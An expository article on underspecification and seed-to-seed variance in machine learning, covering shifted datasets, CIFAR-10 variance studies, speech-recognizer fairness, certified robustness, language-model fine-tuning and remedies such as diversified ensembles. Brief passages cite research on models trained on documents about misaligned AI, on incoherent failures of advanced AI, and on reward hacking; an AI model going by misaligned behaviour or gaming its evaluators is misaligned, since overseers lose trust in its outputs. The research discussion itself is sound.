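| Dataset | Task | Examples from the new source | Largest subset with a reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Any finding or none | 71,433 | 77% |
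| CivilComments | Toxic comments | 52,823 | 47% |
| Camelyon, hospital 5 | Tumour in tissue slides | 146,722 | 41% |
| VLCS | Everyday objects | 2,656 | 30% |
| Camelyon, hospital 4 | Tumour in tissue slides | 129,838 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita | Animals in camera traps | 6,122 | 25% |
| PACS | Objects in different art styles | 3,929 | 6% |

A search over tens of thousands of examples could find something odd by chance, so the result needs checking. Random subsets of examples kept the strong positive correlation. On the examples that models most often got wrong, the correlation was near zero rather than negative, so the method wasn't just picking hard or mislabelled cases. For the X-rays, the correlation also reversed when the search and the check used different families of architecture, although the strength of the reversal changed.

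In Terra Incognita, some of the selected pictures make sense as a group. The selected pictures included partly hidden bobcats and infrared images, while those left out included bobcats in the middle of the frame in daylight, much like the training pictures. The X-ray subset is harder to characterize. A label for miscellaneous conditions of the pleura, the membrane around the lungs, applied to 68% of the subset and 61% of the whole collection. That difference is statistically significant but far too small for a doctor to use the label to tell whether a new patient belongs to the subset.

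The results fit structural conflict, but they don't prove that the best average model has to fail on these patients. A correlation of −0.60 accounts for only 36% of the variation in the transformed accuracies, so some models may do fairly well on both. The models also differed in much more than their seeds, and one kind of architecture may be better on data like its training data and worse on the subset. To establish a conflict, a developer would have to search seriously for a model that does well on both and not find one.

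Salaudeen and colleagues also tested vision-language models without training them on these datasets. Those models showed positive correlations even on the selected examples, from 0.62 to 1.00. These correlations don't necessarily show robustness, because either both sources were equally new to the models or, since many of the datasets are public, both may have been in their training data.

### Large datasets that lack the deciding examples

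The two-feature failure is in one sense caused by scarce data, because a few pictures of an arrow board without cones would have prevented it. But a larger dataset doesn't help if the board and the cones always appear together. A million such pictures are no better than a hundred at showing which of the two the model should rely on.

Teney and colleagues define the underspecification gap as the difference between the information in a dataset and the information needed to do the task as desired. They doubt that larger datasets and networks alone will close it, because the missing information is often knowledge about the task. For example, a model should recognize birds in the street by their shape and ignore the background, but for traffic signs it may be sensible to give colour priority over shape. If two clues always agree in the training data, the model can't learn from that data which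 one to rely on.

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the same point with a simple model of an epidemic, which has nothing to do with neural networks. Each infected person infects $\beta$ others a day and stays infectious for $D$ days. Early on, the number of cases grows at a rate of

$$\beta - \frac{1}{D}$$

so early case counts determine only this difference. Suppose cases are growing at a rate of 0.2 a day. That fits $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 10$, and also $\beta = 0.7$ with $D = 2$. In the first case about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and in the second about 5%. More precise counts from the same early weeks would barely help anyone choose between the two, but a small study of how long patients stay infectious would.

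Adding the deciding examples removes the underspecification but can leave an optimization problem. Suppose one training picture in 1,000 shows a lit board without cones. The gradient now pushes $w_1 - w_2$ towards 1, but only weakly. With a step size of 0.5, a run that starts with a difference of −0.3 needs about 260 steps to get that picture right. The sum of the weights is almost exactly right after one step. If training stops before about step 260, the model still gets the picture wrong because of incomplete optimization.

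Chance also affects whether the dataset contains such a picture. Suppose training sets contain one on average. About 37% of them will have none, and half of the seeds will fail on each of those. If training continues long enough, every seed will produce a correct model on the other 63%, so about 18% of all runs will fail. If a developer crossed data samples with seeds, as described earlier, and applied the law of total variance to the outcomes, they would attribute 61% of the variance to the seed and 39% to the data.

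Such a result wouldn't fit neatly under either data scarcity or underspecification, but it would still be useful. Raising the average number of deciding pictures from one to five would leave fewer than 1% of training sets without any and reduce the share of failed runs from 18% to about 0.3%.

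## Do differences between runs reflect the models or the test?

Retraining with new seeds reveals underspecification only if the runs differ by more than chance would produce. A critical subset usually has few test cases, so equally good models can get different scores on it. One run might miss 9 cases out of 100 and another 14, but the second could do better on a fresh set of cases.

### Sixty thousand runs of one classifier

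In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023), Keller Jordan trained the same small image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, changing only the random seed. The runs averaged 94.42% accuracy on the 10,000 test images. The standard deviation between runs was 0.149 percentage points, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points.

To find out whether the highest-scoring runs were better models, Jordan split the test images into two halves, since a better model should do better on both. The run with the highest score on the first half was no better than average on the second. The top quarter of runs on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 points. Someone who retrained many times and kept the best run would have gained almost nothing on new images.

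The result was different for models trained for 4 passes through the data instead of 64. The standard deviation across runs was 0.56 points, and runs that did well on one half of the test tended to do well on the other.

### Independent errors

How can equally good models get different scores? Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the share of runs that get test image $i$ wrong. If a run's errors on different images are independent, each run in effect tosses a separate biased coin for every image. The variance of the test error between runs is then

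$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$$

For the fully trained classifier, this gives a standard deviation of 0.145 points, very close to the 0.149 that Jordan observed. Errors on pairs of images were also nearly independent. For example, 36.2% of runs classified one image correctly, and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the errors were independent, 21.97% of runs would get both right, and 21.83% did. Of almost 50 million pairs of test images, only five departed from independence by more than two points.

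A run's true error is its error rate on an unlimited supply of inputs from the same source. To estimate how much true error varies between runs, Jordan subtracts the variance that independent errors would produce:

$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(\mathrm{Var}(\text{test error}) - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)\right)$$

By this estimate, the standard deviation of true error is 0.033 points, less than a quarter of the observed spread. For the runs with only four passes, it is 0.52 points, compared with an observed 0.56, so those models did differ in quality.

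The estimate equals the average covariance between errors on different images. It is large when runs that miss one image tend to miss others too, which underspecification can cause. Suppose 100 test images show a lit arrow board without cones, and half the runs get all of them wrong while the other half get them all right. Each image then has an $\varepsilon_i$ of 50%. If errors were independent, the runs' error rates would have a standard deviation of 5 points, but here it is 50 points.

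### How much spread to expect on a small subset

For tasks with two possible answers, Jordan derived a shortcut that needs only the average error and the number of test cases:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{test error}) \approx \frac{\text{error}}{2n}$$

This assumes that the runs are equally good and that, as a group, they are calibrated. Calibrated means, for example, that of the pictures 30% of runs label "closed", 30% really show a closed lane.

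To see where the formula comes from, take all the pictures that a share $q$ of runs label "closed". If the runs are calibrated, a share $q$ of these lanes are closed, and a run wrongly calls such a lane open with probability $1-q$. The other $1-q$ are open, and a run wrongly calls such a lane closed with probability $q$. The expected error is therefore

$$q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q)$$

The variance between runs on each of these pictures is $q(1-q)$, which is half the error. Averaging over $n$ pictures with independent errors divides the variance by $n$. Jordan checked the formula on 511 tasks, each made by dividing CIFAR-10's ten classes into two groups. It explained 99.6% of the differences between tasks in how much their runs varied.

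With 100 cases and an error of 10%, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.10/200} \approx 0.022$, or about 2.2 points. The table shows how this changes with the size of the test:

| Test cases from the subset | Standard deviation between equally good runs | Typical gap between the best and worst of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.2 points | 6.9 points |
| 400 | 1.1 points | 3.4 points |
| 1,000 | 0.7 points | 2.2 points |
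| 10,000 | 0.2 points | 0.7 points |

A developer who tests ten runs on 100 cases and sees error rates from 7% to 14% has no evidence that the runs differ.

The usual standard error for 100 cases would be 3.0 points instead of 2.2. It is larger because it also includes chance in which cases were selected for the test, but every run uses the same cases. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, the usual formula would have overestimated the variance between runs by a factor of about 2.5.

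Runs that are calibrated on average may not be calibrated on a critical subset. If every run misses the same ten cases out of 100 and no others, the error is 10% and doesn't vary between runs. If a random 10% of runs miss each case, the error is still 10% on average, but its standard deviation between runs is 3.0 percentage points. The corrected estimator is safer here because it uses each case's own $\varepsilon_i$ and doesn't assume calibration. When there are $k$ possible answers instead of two, calibration guarantees only that the variance is at least $\text{error}/(nk)$.

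In *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (Jordan, 2024), averaging a network's answers over several shifted and mirrored copies of each image reduced the standard deviation of test-set accuracy from 0.157 to 0.128 points, but a measure of calibration error rose from 0.031 to 0.053. The main finding held across six versions of the training procedure, with 10,000 runs of each, as the standard deviation of true accuracy was never more than 0.037 points.

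Few developers can do thousands of runs, and a standard deviation estimated from ten runs is typically off by about a quarter. So if chance alone predicts a spread of 2.2 points, an observed spread of 2.5 is not evidence of a real difference between the models, but a spread of 6 would be.

Searching many subsets for disagreement raises the risk of a false alarm. Adu Bonsu (2026), in *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, compared two types of model, rather than two seeds, on 158 groups of intensive-care patients. The models' performance differed by more than a preset minimum in nine groups, but only one of these, patients with heart conditions, was large enough for a reliable conclusion.

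### When runs really differ

Jordan found two exceptions to the rule that fully trained runs are about equally good, one of which is unstable fine-tuning. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger, so it makes sense to retrain the larger model several times and keep the best run.

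The other exception matters more for rare cases. Jordan trained 1,000 classifiers on ImageNet and tested them on photographs from the same source and on four other collections:

| Test images | Estimated standard deviation of true accuracy |
|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.034 points |
| ImageNet-V2, collected to resemble ImageNet | 0.071 points |
| ObjectNet, objects in unusual positions and settings | 0.179 points |
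| ImageNet-R, art and other renditions | 0.181 points |
| ImageNet-Sketch, drawings | 0.257 points |

On the drawings, a typical set of 50 runs would include two whose true accuracies differ by more than one point.

Jordan's results are compatible with the earlier evidence for underspecification, such as D'Amour and colleagues' tests of ImageNet classifiers on pixelated images. Jordan's estimates suggest that runs with equal held-out error are even closer on ordinary images than their test scores imply, and that the differences on unfamiliar images are real differences between the models.

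A run's performance on one kind of unfamiliar image was also a poor guide to its performance on another. Accuracy on drawings explained about 0.1% of the variation in accuracy on ObjectNet and 14% on ImageNet-R, which also contains many sketch-like pictures. A developer who picks the best run on one stress test therefore can't assume it will do well on others.

It isn't known why unfamiliar images bring out these differences. Jordan points to a 2024 theory by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, who showed for a simple statistical model that predictions can depend more on the starting weights when inputs fall outside the range of the training data. The arrow board and the cones were an example of this.

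Runs with nearly equal true errors can still behave differently on a critical subset, even if it comes from the same source as the other inputs. If the subset makes up 0.1% of inputs and the error on it has a standard deviation of 33 points between runs, it adds only 0.033 points to the standard deviation of the average error. That would account for all of the real variation that Jordan estimated for CIFAR-10. Such a subset probably wasn't the cause there, because if errors on ten test images (0.1% of the test set) had risen and fallen together, they would have produced 45 strongly linked pairs, and Jordan found only five. But the estimated variation in average error could not have ruled this out on its own.

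A fixed seed can make a result repeatable, but a small change to the code or hardware may still produce a model as different as one from a new seed. Jordan multiplied one starting weight by 1.001 and trained again with the same seed. The two finished networks disagreed on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for networks with different seeds. Changing the numerical precision of the first training step had a similar effect.

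### Six runs of a speech recognizer

Real differences between runs can be large, as they were for the speech recognizer that Ginjala and colleagues studied in September 2026. Its six runs came from fine-tuning a model with about two billion weights on 460 hours of clear audiobook speech, and they did almost equally well on familiar recordings but not on others. Three runs of a model with eight billion weights showed the same pattern. Their word error rates were within 0.06 points of one another on held-out audiobook recordings but as much as 2.66 points apart on Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers.

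Of the speaker groups tested, the recognizer did worst on Black speakers, and its error rate for them varied by 4.68 points across the six runs. Studies of this kind usually report an interval based on resampling the test recordings for a single run. That interval was 1.76 points wide here, so the spread between runs was 2.7 times as large.

To check whether the test caused the differences between runs, Ginjala and colleagues enlarged their set of accented speech from 2,333 recordings to 8,998. They measured the ratio of the worst-served accent group's error rate to the best-served group's. For a single run, the interval around this ratio became nine times narrower, but the ratio's standard deviation between runs hardly changed, from 1.27 to 1.22. If the small test had caused the variation between runs, that variation would have shrunk too.

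The accent ratio had a correlation of 0.94 with the overall error rate, so these runs differed mainly in how well they handled unfamiliar speech in general. Differences between ethnic groups were less closely related to overall accuracy. The researchers measured these differences as the gap between the highest and lowest group error rates, divided by the overall rate. About 81% of the variance in this measure between runs remained after they adjusted for overall accuracy.

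The random seed sometimes mattered more than a deliberate design choice. Across nine models, one for each combination of three seeds and three levels of audio compression, the seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation in the ethnicity gap and compression for 8.3%. But compression accounted for about 90% of the variation in the gender and age gaps.

When the training data grew from 100 to 460 hours of clear speech, the standard deviation of the ethnicity gap across seeds rose by 37%. Adding 500 hours of more varied and difficult speech made the runs more alike. The seed caused more spread than compression in 23 of 30 comparisons with 460 hours, but in only 6 with 960 hours.

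We would expect this if the clear recordings did not determine how the model behaves on other speech. But the larger dataset had more speech as well as more variety. An experiment that held the amount of speech fixed also suggested that variety mattered, though it had too few runs for a firm conclusion.

From the spread between seeds, the researchers calculated how far apart two systems must be before a comparison of one run of each means much. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between seeds, the difference should exceed

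$$1.96\sqrt{2}\,\sigma \approx 2.77\,\sigma$$

For the ethnicity gap, $\sigma$ was 0.108 after training on 460 hours, so the threshold is 0.30. This threshold is only a rough guide because $\sigma$ was estimated from six runs.

### Data order as a source of variation

All six runs of the speech recognizer started from the same weights, so the seed could affect only the order of the training examples and dropout. When Ginjala and colleagues turned dropout off, 78% of the standard deviation in the ethnicity gap remained. Data order was probably the main cause of the variation between runs, although they did not control small differences in how the processors added up numbers.

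*On the impact of machine learning randomness on group fairness* (Ganesh and colleagues, 2023) found that differences in how classifiers treat groups vary sharply between runs, mostly because of data order. For overall accuracy on CIFAR-10, by contrast, varying only the starting weights had produced as much spread as varying everything. The starting weights never varied in the speech experiment, so it can't show whether they would have mattered as much as data order.

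The standard deviation of the ethnicity gap was 20% higher after three training passes than after one, so the extra passes did not average out the effect of the data order.

### Certified robustness

A model is certifiably robust on an input if a computer can prove that no small change to the input alters the model's answer. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks to recognize handwritten digits from MNIST, each with a different seed. The networks' accuracy averaged 99.47%, with a standard deviation of 0.057 points. The researchers then tried to certify each network on the same 100 digits, allowing every pixel to change by up to a fixed amount. They certified an average of 54.3% of the digits per network, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points.

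With 100 inputs, independent successes and failures can produce a standard deviation of at most 5 points, so almost all of this spread must come from differences between the networks. Splitting the digits into two halves led to the same conclusion, because the networks' results on the two halves had a correlation of at least 0.966 at every tolerance tested.

The evidence is weaker for their other task, detecting frost in pictures of Mars. At five of the six tolerances, the standard deviation was between 4.9 and 6.3 points, which was not much more than chance could produce. The correlation between halves was as low as 0.31. Le and Cao conclude that a lucky seed may not keep its advantage on new data, but with only 50 pictures in each half, the networks may not have differed much to begin with.

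Le and Cao stopped training once a network reached a set test accuracy, which partly explains why accuracy varied so little. They also limited each proof attempt to five minutes, so a failed attempt doesn't show that a harmful change exists, and some of the spread between networks may reflect how easy each one is to analyse.

Le and Cao also surveyed 11 papers that proposed ways to improve certified robustness. The largest improvement was 9.85 points, and none of the papers gave confidence intervals. Those papers used other models and training methods, so the comparison doesn't prove that their improvements were due to chance, but it is a good reason to repeat their experiments with several seeds.

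### Fine-tuning and pretraining language models

A single unlucky run can also mislead researchers who work with large language models. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6 with about 36 billion weights to reason in Greek. They did this three times with different seeds and tested each model on 1,000 questions:

| Seed | Average score | Logic score | Answers not in the requested form |
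|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The average covers mathematics, common sense and logic. If the three count equally, the drop in logic accounts for nearly all of the second run's low score. That suggests a specific failure rather than many small, unrelated errors. The researchers describe a case where changing the seed cut a model's success rate on true statements from 84.7% to 17.3%, because the model started answering "unknown" instead of "true". Its results on the other two kinds of statement did not change.

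The range of 7.7 points was larger than any effect of data or training method that Kirouane and Petrocheilos had measured, so they withdrew five conclusions. One comparison still held, a difference of 6.9 points measured across 15 separately trained models. They calculated that, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points between seeds, reliably detecting a difference of 6.3 points would take about 11 runs of each method. But that standard deviation was estimated from only three runs, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

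Some behaviours were much more stable than accuracy. All three models reasoned in Greek when the question was in Greek, and the typical length of their reasoning varied only from 132 to 152 words.

Repeating pretraining is far more expensive. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) assembled 50 pretraining runs of small models, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. The runs at each size differed in their starting weights and in how the training text was ordered and divided into batches.

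Accuracy on standard multiple-choice tests was similar across seeds, except for two runs of the largest model. Those were also the only two runs in which the training loss spiked, so their different scores are unlikely to be due to chance.

The models' individual answers agreed less well. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance:

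$$\kappa = \frac{a-c}{1-c}$$

Here $a$ is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer, and $c$ is the share expected by chance. On two science tests, kappa settled at about 0.5. If chance agreement is 25%, as it would be with four equally common answers, a kappa of 0.5 means the models agreed on about 62.5% of questions.

Two equally good models can disagree in this way. If runs are calibrated as a group, the rate at which two of them disagree equals their error rate, so two models that each get 37.5% of the questions wrong would disagree on 37.5% of them.

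Gender bias is the closest to a safety concern among the behaviours that van der Wal and colleagues tested. Bias scores varied a lot between seeds, which the researchers attribute mainly to small, unreliable tests rather than real differences in bias. Applying the corrected estimator to the individual answers would help check this. The results also can't show how strongly the seed affects much larger models or behaviour that developers add after pretraining, such as refusing harmful requests.

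### Repeated answers from one model

Variation between one language model's answers to the same question is easy to confuse with the effect of the training seed. Suppose that a developer trains four models and asks each of them the same safety question many times. Here are two possible results:

| | Wrong answers, run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Variation within a run | Variation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
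| Case A | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | none | large |
| Case B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | large | none |

The average error is 50% in both cases. In case A, a developer who had trained only run 2 would see the same mistake every time and might think that the training data made it inevitable. In case B, a developer who asked each model only once might see two right answers and two wrong ones, and wrongly conclude that the seed caused the difference.

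Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied variation within single models. They use the terms bias and variance, but state clearly that they draw repeated answers from a fixed model instead of retraining it. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question, and for some tests they also varied the worked examples in the prompt. Their main measure is the share of error that comes from variance:

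$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{error}_i}$$

A value of 0 means the model makes the same mistakes every time. In case A, run 2 would score 0 even though retraining would fix the mistake half the time.

Hägele and colleagues tested models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI risk. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of error that came from variance. The effect of model size depended on the task. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions they were about as inconsistent or more so. The researchers conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

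Critics have questioned that conclusion more than the measurements. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the technical meaning of "incoherence" differs from the ordinary one. The measure is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise while a model improves. If a model's bias falls from 30 points to 1 and its variance falls from 10 points to 3, its incoherence rises from 25% to 75%.

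*Another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments do not settle the conclusion. One problem is that models tend to reason longer about harder questions, as Hägele and colleagues acknowledge. They partly addressed this by comparing longer and shorter answers to the same question, and found that the longer ones were more inconsistent even though accuracy was similar. Question difficulty is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, but the comparison doesn't show that long reasoning causes the inconsistency.

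*the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines problems with different causes and remedies. Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, adds that a model can give consistent answers that gradually drift from the truth. Kinne founded a company that offers a way to detect such drift, but the point is sound. Consistency is not evidence that an answer is right, as run 2 in case A shows.

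The conclusion also depends on Hägele and colleagues' assumption that the training objectives for their tasks were well specified. They expect bias to dominate where an objective rewards the wrong thing.

Combining answers from one model also has a different effect from combining several models. When the researchers averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each science question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, but the bias stayed the same. In case A, averaging any number of run 2's answers would still give the wrong result.

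## Remedies when the training data leave the behaviour open

If separate training runs have equal held-out error but really behave differently on the critical subset, the training data don't contain the information needed to choose between them. More data of the same kind or longer training won't supply it, as the arrow board and the cones showed. A larger network won't either, because it can express more functions and so usually increases the number of models that fit the data.

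Any of these changes may make training produce a different model, possibly a better one, but held-out error wouldn't show whether it was better. A developer therefore has to add the missing information or limit the harm from not having it.

### Adding examples and constraints

Targeted collection is expensive when rare cases vary a lot, but here a few well-chosen examples may be enough, because they only have to separate one feature from another. A developer can find these examples by running two models on unlabelled recordings and asking people to label the cases where the models' answers differ.

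Augmentation creates new examples by editing existing ones. A developer could remove the cones from pictures of closed lanes, leave the lit arrow board in place and keep the label "closed". In the earlier example, the board and the cones always appeared together, so the original pictures require only that $w_1+w_2=1$. The edited pictures also require $w_1-w_2=1$, so the only solution is (1, 0), which relies on the board alone.

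A wrong constraint can make the failure more common. Suppose the developer believes that the cones determine whether a lane is closed, removes the board instead and keeps the label "closed". The only solution is now (0, 1), and every seed produces a model that drives into a closed lane without cones, up from half of all seeds before. The error on unedited held-out pictures is still zero, so ordinary validation won't reveal the mistake.

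Many augmentations rely on an assumption of this kind. Teney and colleagues point out that rotating pictures while keeping their labels may help a model recognize flowers but not traffic signs, because the direction of an arrow can change what a sign means. It makes sense to check each assumption on real examples before building it into training.

Developers of language models can also supply the missing information in writing. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about how the model should behave, then fine-tuned them on examples. In one experiment, one model's documents linked its cheese preferences to affordability, and another's linked them to pro-American values. The researchers then fine-tuned both models identically on those preferences, but each model generalized according to the value in its own documents.

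The effect may not survive later training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that documents about misaligned AI worsened a model's behaviour in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. It also did not carry over to more realistic chat and agent tests, where models trained on documents about aligned AI and models trained on documents about misaligned AI scored much the same. The two teams used different documents, so their results are compatible, but a developer should test the behaviour again after the last stage of training.

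### Training models to use different features

Sometimes nobody knows which features the data fail to separate. The method of Teney and colleagues looks for them by training several models that have to fit the same data in different ways:

1. **Train the models together.** They have the same design and the same training data but different starting weights.
2. **Penalize similar features.** For each training input, compute how each model's output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. This list of numbers is the input gradient. The penalty for a pair of models is

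$$\cos^2\big(\nabla_x f_1(x),\, \nabla_x f_2(x)\big)$$

which is 1 if the two gradients point in the same or opposite directions and 0 if they are at right angles.

3. **Penalize unnatural features.** Use unlabelled images to learn how natural images vary, and penalize any part of a gradient that doesn't match such variation. Otherwise the models can satisfy the previous penalty by reacting to different isolated pixels.
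4. **Fine-tune.** Remove both penalties and train each model further on the parts of the input that matter most to it.
5. **Select and combine.** Use extra information to pick the best models, then train a new model on the parts of the input that the chosen ones use.

For the arrow board and the cones, the second step is enough. The input gradient of a linear model is just its weights, and for two models with weights $w$ and $v$,

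$$w\cdot v = \tfrac12\big[(w_1+w_2)(v_1+v_2)+(w_1-w_2)(v_1-v_2)\big]$$

Both sums equal 1 because both models fit the data. If the gradients are at right angles, the left side is zero, so the product of the two differences must be −1. Those differences are the models' outputs for a board without cones, so one model answers "closed" and the other "open". The developer then only has to find out which is right.

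The researchers tested the method on collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a vehicle. In training, each of the four was enough to give the right answer. Each of four test sets then made only one of them informative. The table gives the accuracy of the best model on each test set, averaged over the four:

| Training method | Number of models | Average accuracy |
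|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8 | 62.5% |
| Penalty on similar features | 8 | 63.0% |
| Penalty on similar features | 1,024 | 71.9% |
| Both penalties | 8 | 76.2% |
| Both penalties, then fine-tuning | 8 | 84.8% |

Models trained the ordinary way relied only on the handwritten digit and did no better than guessing on the other three test sets. Combining the best models raised the average to 85.4%, close to the 85.5% achieved by training directly on the test conditions.

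On the Camelyon17 tumour slides, the method raised accuracy at a new hospital from 68.4% to 82.5%. But all these results assume that someone always picks the best model, and on the slides, the best model for one new set of images was typically not the best for another. Choosing may take few labels, because accuracy on 1% of the new hospital's images, fewer than 1,000, had a correlation of 0.9987 with accuracy on all of them.

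### Choosing between models with a few labels

DivDis, the method in *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022), includes a step for choosing between behaviours that fit the training data equally well. In the paper's example, every cow in the labelled photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, so a model could label them all correctly by recognizing either the animal or the background. DivDis also needs unlabelled photographs from where the model will be used, including some of cows on sand.

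1. **Fit the labels.** Train one network with two or more output layers, called heads, each of which has to classify the labelled pictures correctly.
2. **Diversify.** At the same time, make the heads' answers on the unlabelled pictures statistically independent, by reducing their mutual information:

$$\sum_{a,b} P(a,b)\,\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

Here $P(a,b)$ is the share of unlabelled pictures for which the first head predicts $a$ and the second predicts $b$. $P(a)$ is the share for which the first head predicts $a$, and $P(b)$ is the share for which the second predicts $b$. An optional penalty keeps a head from making the same prediction for nearly every picture.

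3. **Disambiguate.** Find the unlabelled pictures on which the heads disagree most, ask a person to label a few, and keep the head that gets the most right.

Training the heads to disagree as often as possible can leave them relying on the same feature. A head that always contradicts a background detector still uses the background, and its mutual information with the detector is as high as if it always agreed.

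Lee and colleagues removed all the exceptions from the Waterbirds training data, so every waterbird appeared on water and every landbird on land. DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble of two models. It did better with four labels than two other methods did with 128. On Camelyon17, it reached 90.4%, compared with 86.7% for the best of five other methods that used unlabelled images.

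DivDis did less well on CelebA, where its worst-group accuracy was only 55.0%, whether the researchers used group labels to tune its settings or tuned it for average accuracy. The best competing method reached 81.1% when tuned with group labels, but only 40.6% when tuned for average accuracy, so DivDis's main advantage there was that it didn't need group labels.

### When forced disagreement goes wrong

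Training models to disagree is itself a constraint, and it can be the wrong one. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) compares DivDis with D-BAT, which trains a second model to contradict the first on every unlabelled picture.

Suppose there are two equally common classes and the first model follows the background, which gives the right answer for a share $r$ of the unlabelled pictures. A second model that always contradicts the first is right on the remaining $1-r$, so it is perfect if the background is always wrong but no better than chance if the background is right half the time. DivDis has the opposite problem, because a model that recognizes the animal agrees with the background model on a share $r$ of the pictures, and the two are independent only if $r$ is one half.

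In experiments with real images, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points as $r$ moved away from the value that suited each method. Before choosing a method, a developer therefore needs to know roughly how often the misleading feature fails in the unlabelled data.

The methods also depend on the network, and they work when it already tends towards useful features. Using the second-best combination of architecture and pretraining instead of the best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points, and training up to five models instead of two didn't make up for it. Benoit and colleagues also proved that diversity alone guarantees very little. With two possible answers and $n$ new pictures, there can be $2n-1$ models that all fit the training data and disagree with one another on at least half of the new pictures, yet none is right on more than half.

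### Selecting a run by stress test

A less demanding approach is to train several ordinary runs and keep the one that does best on a stress test. This works only if the runs differ and some of them behave well. If half of all seeds produce a safe model, five runs have a 97% chance of including at least one. If only one seed in 2,500 does, as when the cones were more conspicuous than the board, the developer would probably never find a safe model this way.

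The run with the lowest test error will look better than it is, because choosing the lowest score favours luck on the test cases as well as low true error. Suppose each of ten runs has a 10% chance of getting any given test case wrong, independently of the other runs and cases. On 100 cases, their scores would have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The best of ten normally distributed scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations better than the mean, so the selected run would typically score about 5.4%, but its error on new cases would still be 10%.

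If the runs also differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of their true errors and $\sigma$ the standard deviation due to chance. When both are normally distributed, the real part is on average

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

of the lead. If both are 3 points, half of the lead is real, so the winner would score about 3.5% and have a true error of about 6.7%. Selection would have helped, but the score would still make the error look only about half as large as it is.

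Comparing more runs increases the distortion, though slowly. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, derived a limit for a similar problem, in which a system picks the highest-scoring of $K$ candidate answers. If large scoring errors are no more common than in a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the winner's score is too high by at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln K}$$

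on average, apart from any constant bias. That is about 2.1 standard deviations for ten candidates and 3.7 for a thousand.

To get an unbiased estimate of error, a developer can use half of the stress-test cases to choose a run and the other half to measure its error. All the pictures from one construction zone have to stay in the same half. If the developer picks another run because of a poor result on the second half, that half has also been used for selection, and the final check needs new cases. The chosen run also needs testing on other kinds of unfamiliar input, because success on one kind was a poor predictor of success on another for Jordan's classifiers.

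### Averaging models and flagging disagreement

An ensemble keeps several runs instead of picking one. Averaging their outputs reduces errors that vary randomly between runs, but it can't settle a question that the training data leave open. If half the runs give a closed lane a probability of 0.95 and the other half 0.05, the average is 0.5, which doesn't resolve the disagreement. The result of a majority vote would depend on which runs were included.

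When separately trained models disagree, the system can still ask a person or switch to a safe default, such as slowing down. To detect the disagreement, it has to compare the models' separate outputs, because the average can hide it. If five models give a probability near 0 and five give one near 1, the average is about 0.5, the same as when all ten give 0.5. But when all ten give 0.5, the likely reason is that the input lacks the needed information, for example because glare hides the lane, and retraining wouldn't help with that.

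How often disagreement reveals an error depends on how many runs make it. The table shows what an ensemble of five independent runs would do on a single case:

| Share of all possible runs that get the case wrong | All five right | Runs disagree | All five wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | 41% | 0.001% |
| 50% | 3% | 94% | 3% |
| 90% | 0.001% | 41% | 59% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Disagreement between training runs is most useful as a warning when the runs split evenly, which is also when averaging their predictions helps least. If every run makes the same error, the runs don't disagree, so there is no warning.

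False alarms limit how far a system can rely on such flags. Suppose the runs split evenly on a critical subset that makes up 0.1% of inputs, and the five runs also disagree on 5% of ordinary inputs. Only about one flag in 54 would then come from the critical subset. Slowing down briefly at every flag might be acceptable, but calling a remote assistant each time probably wouldn't be.

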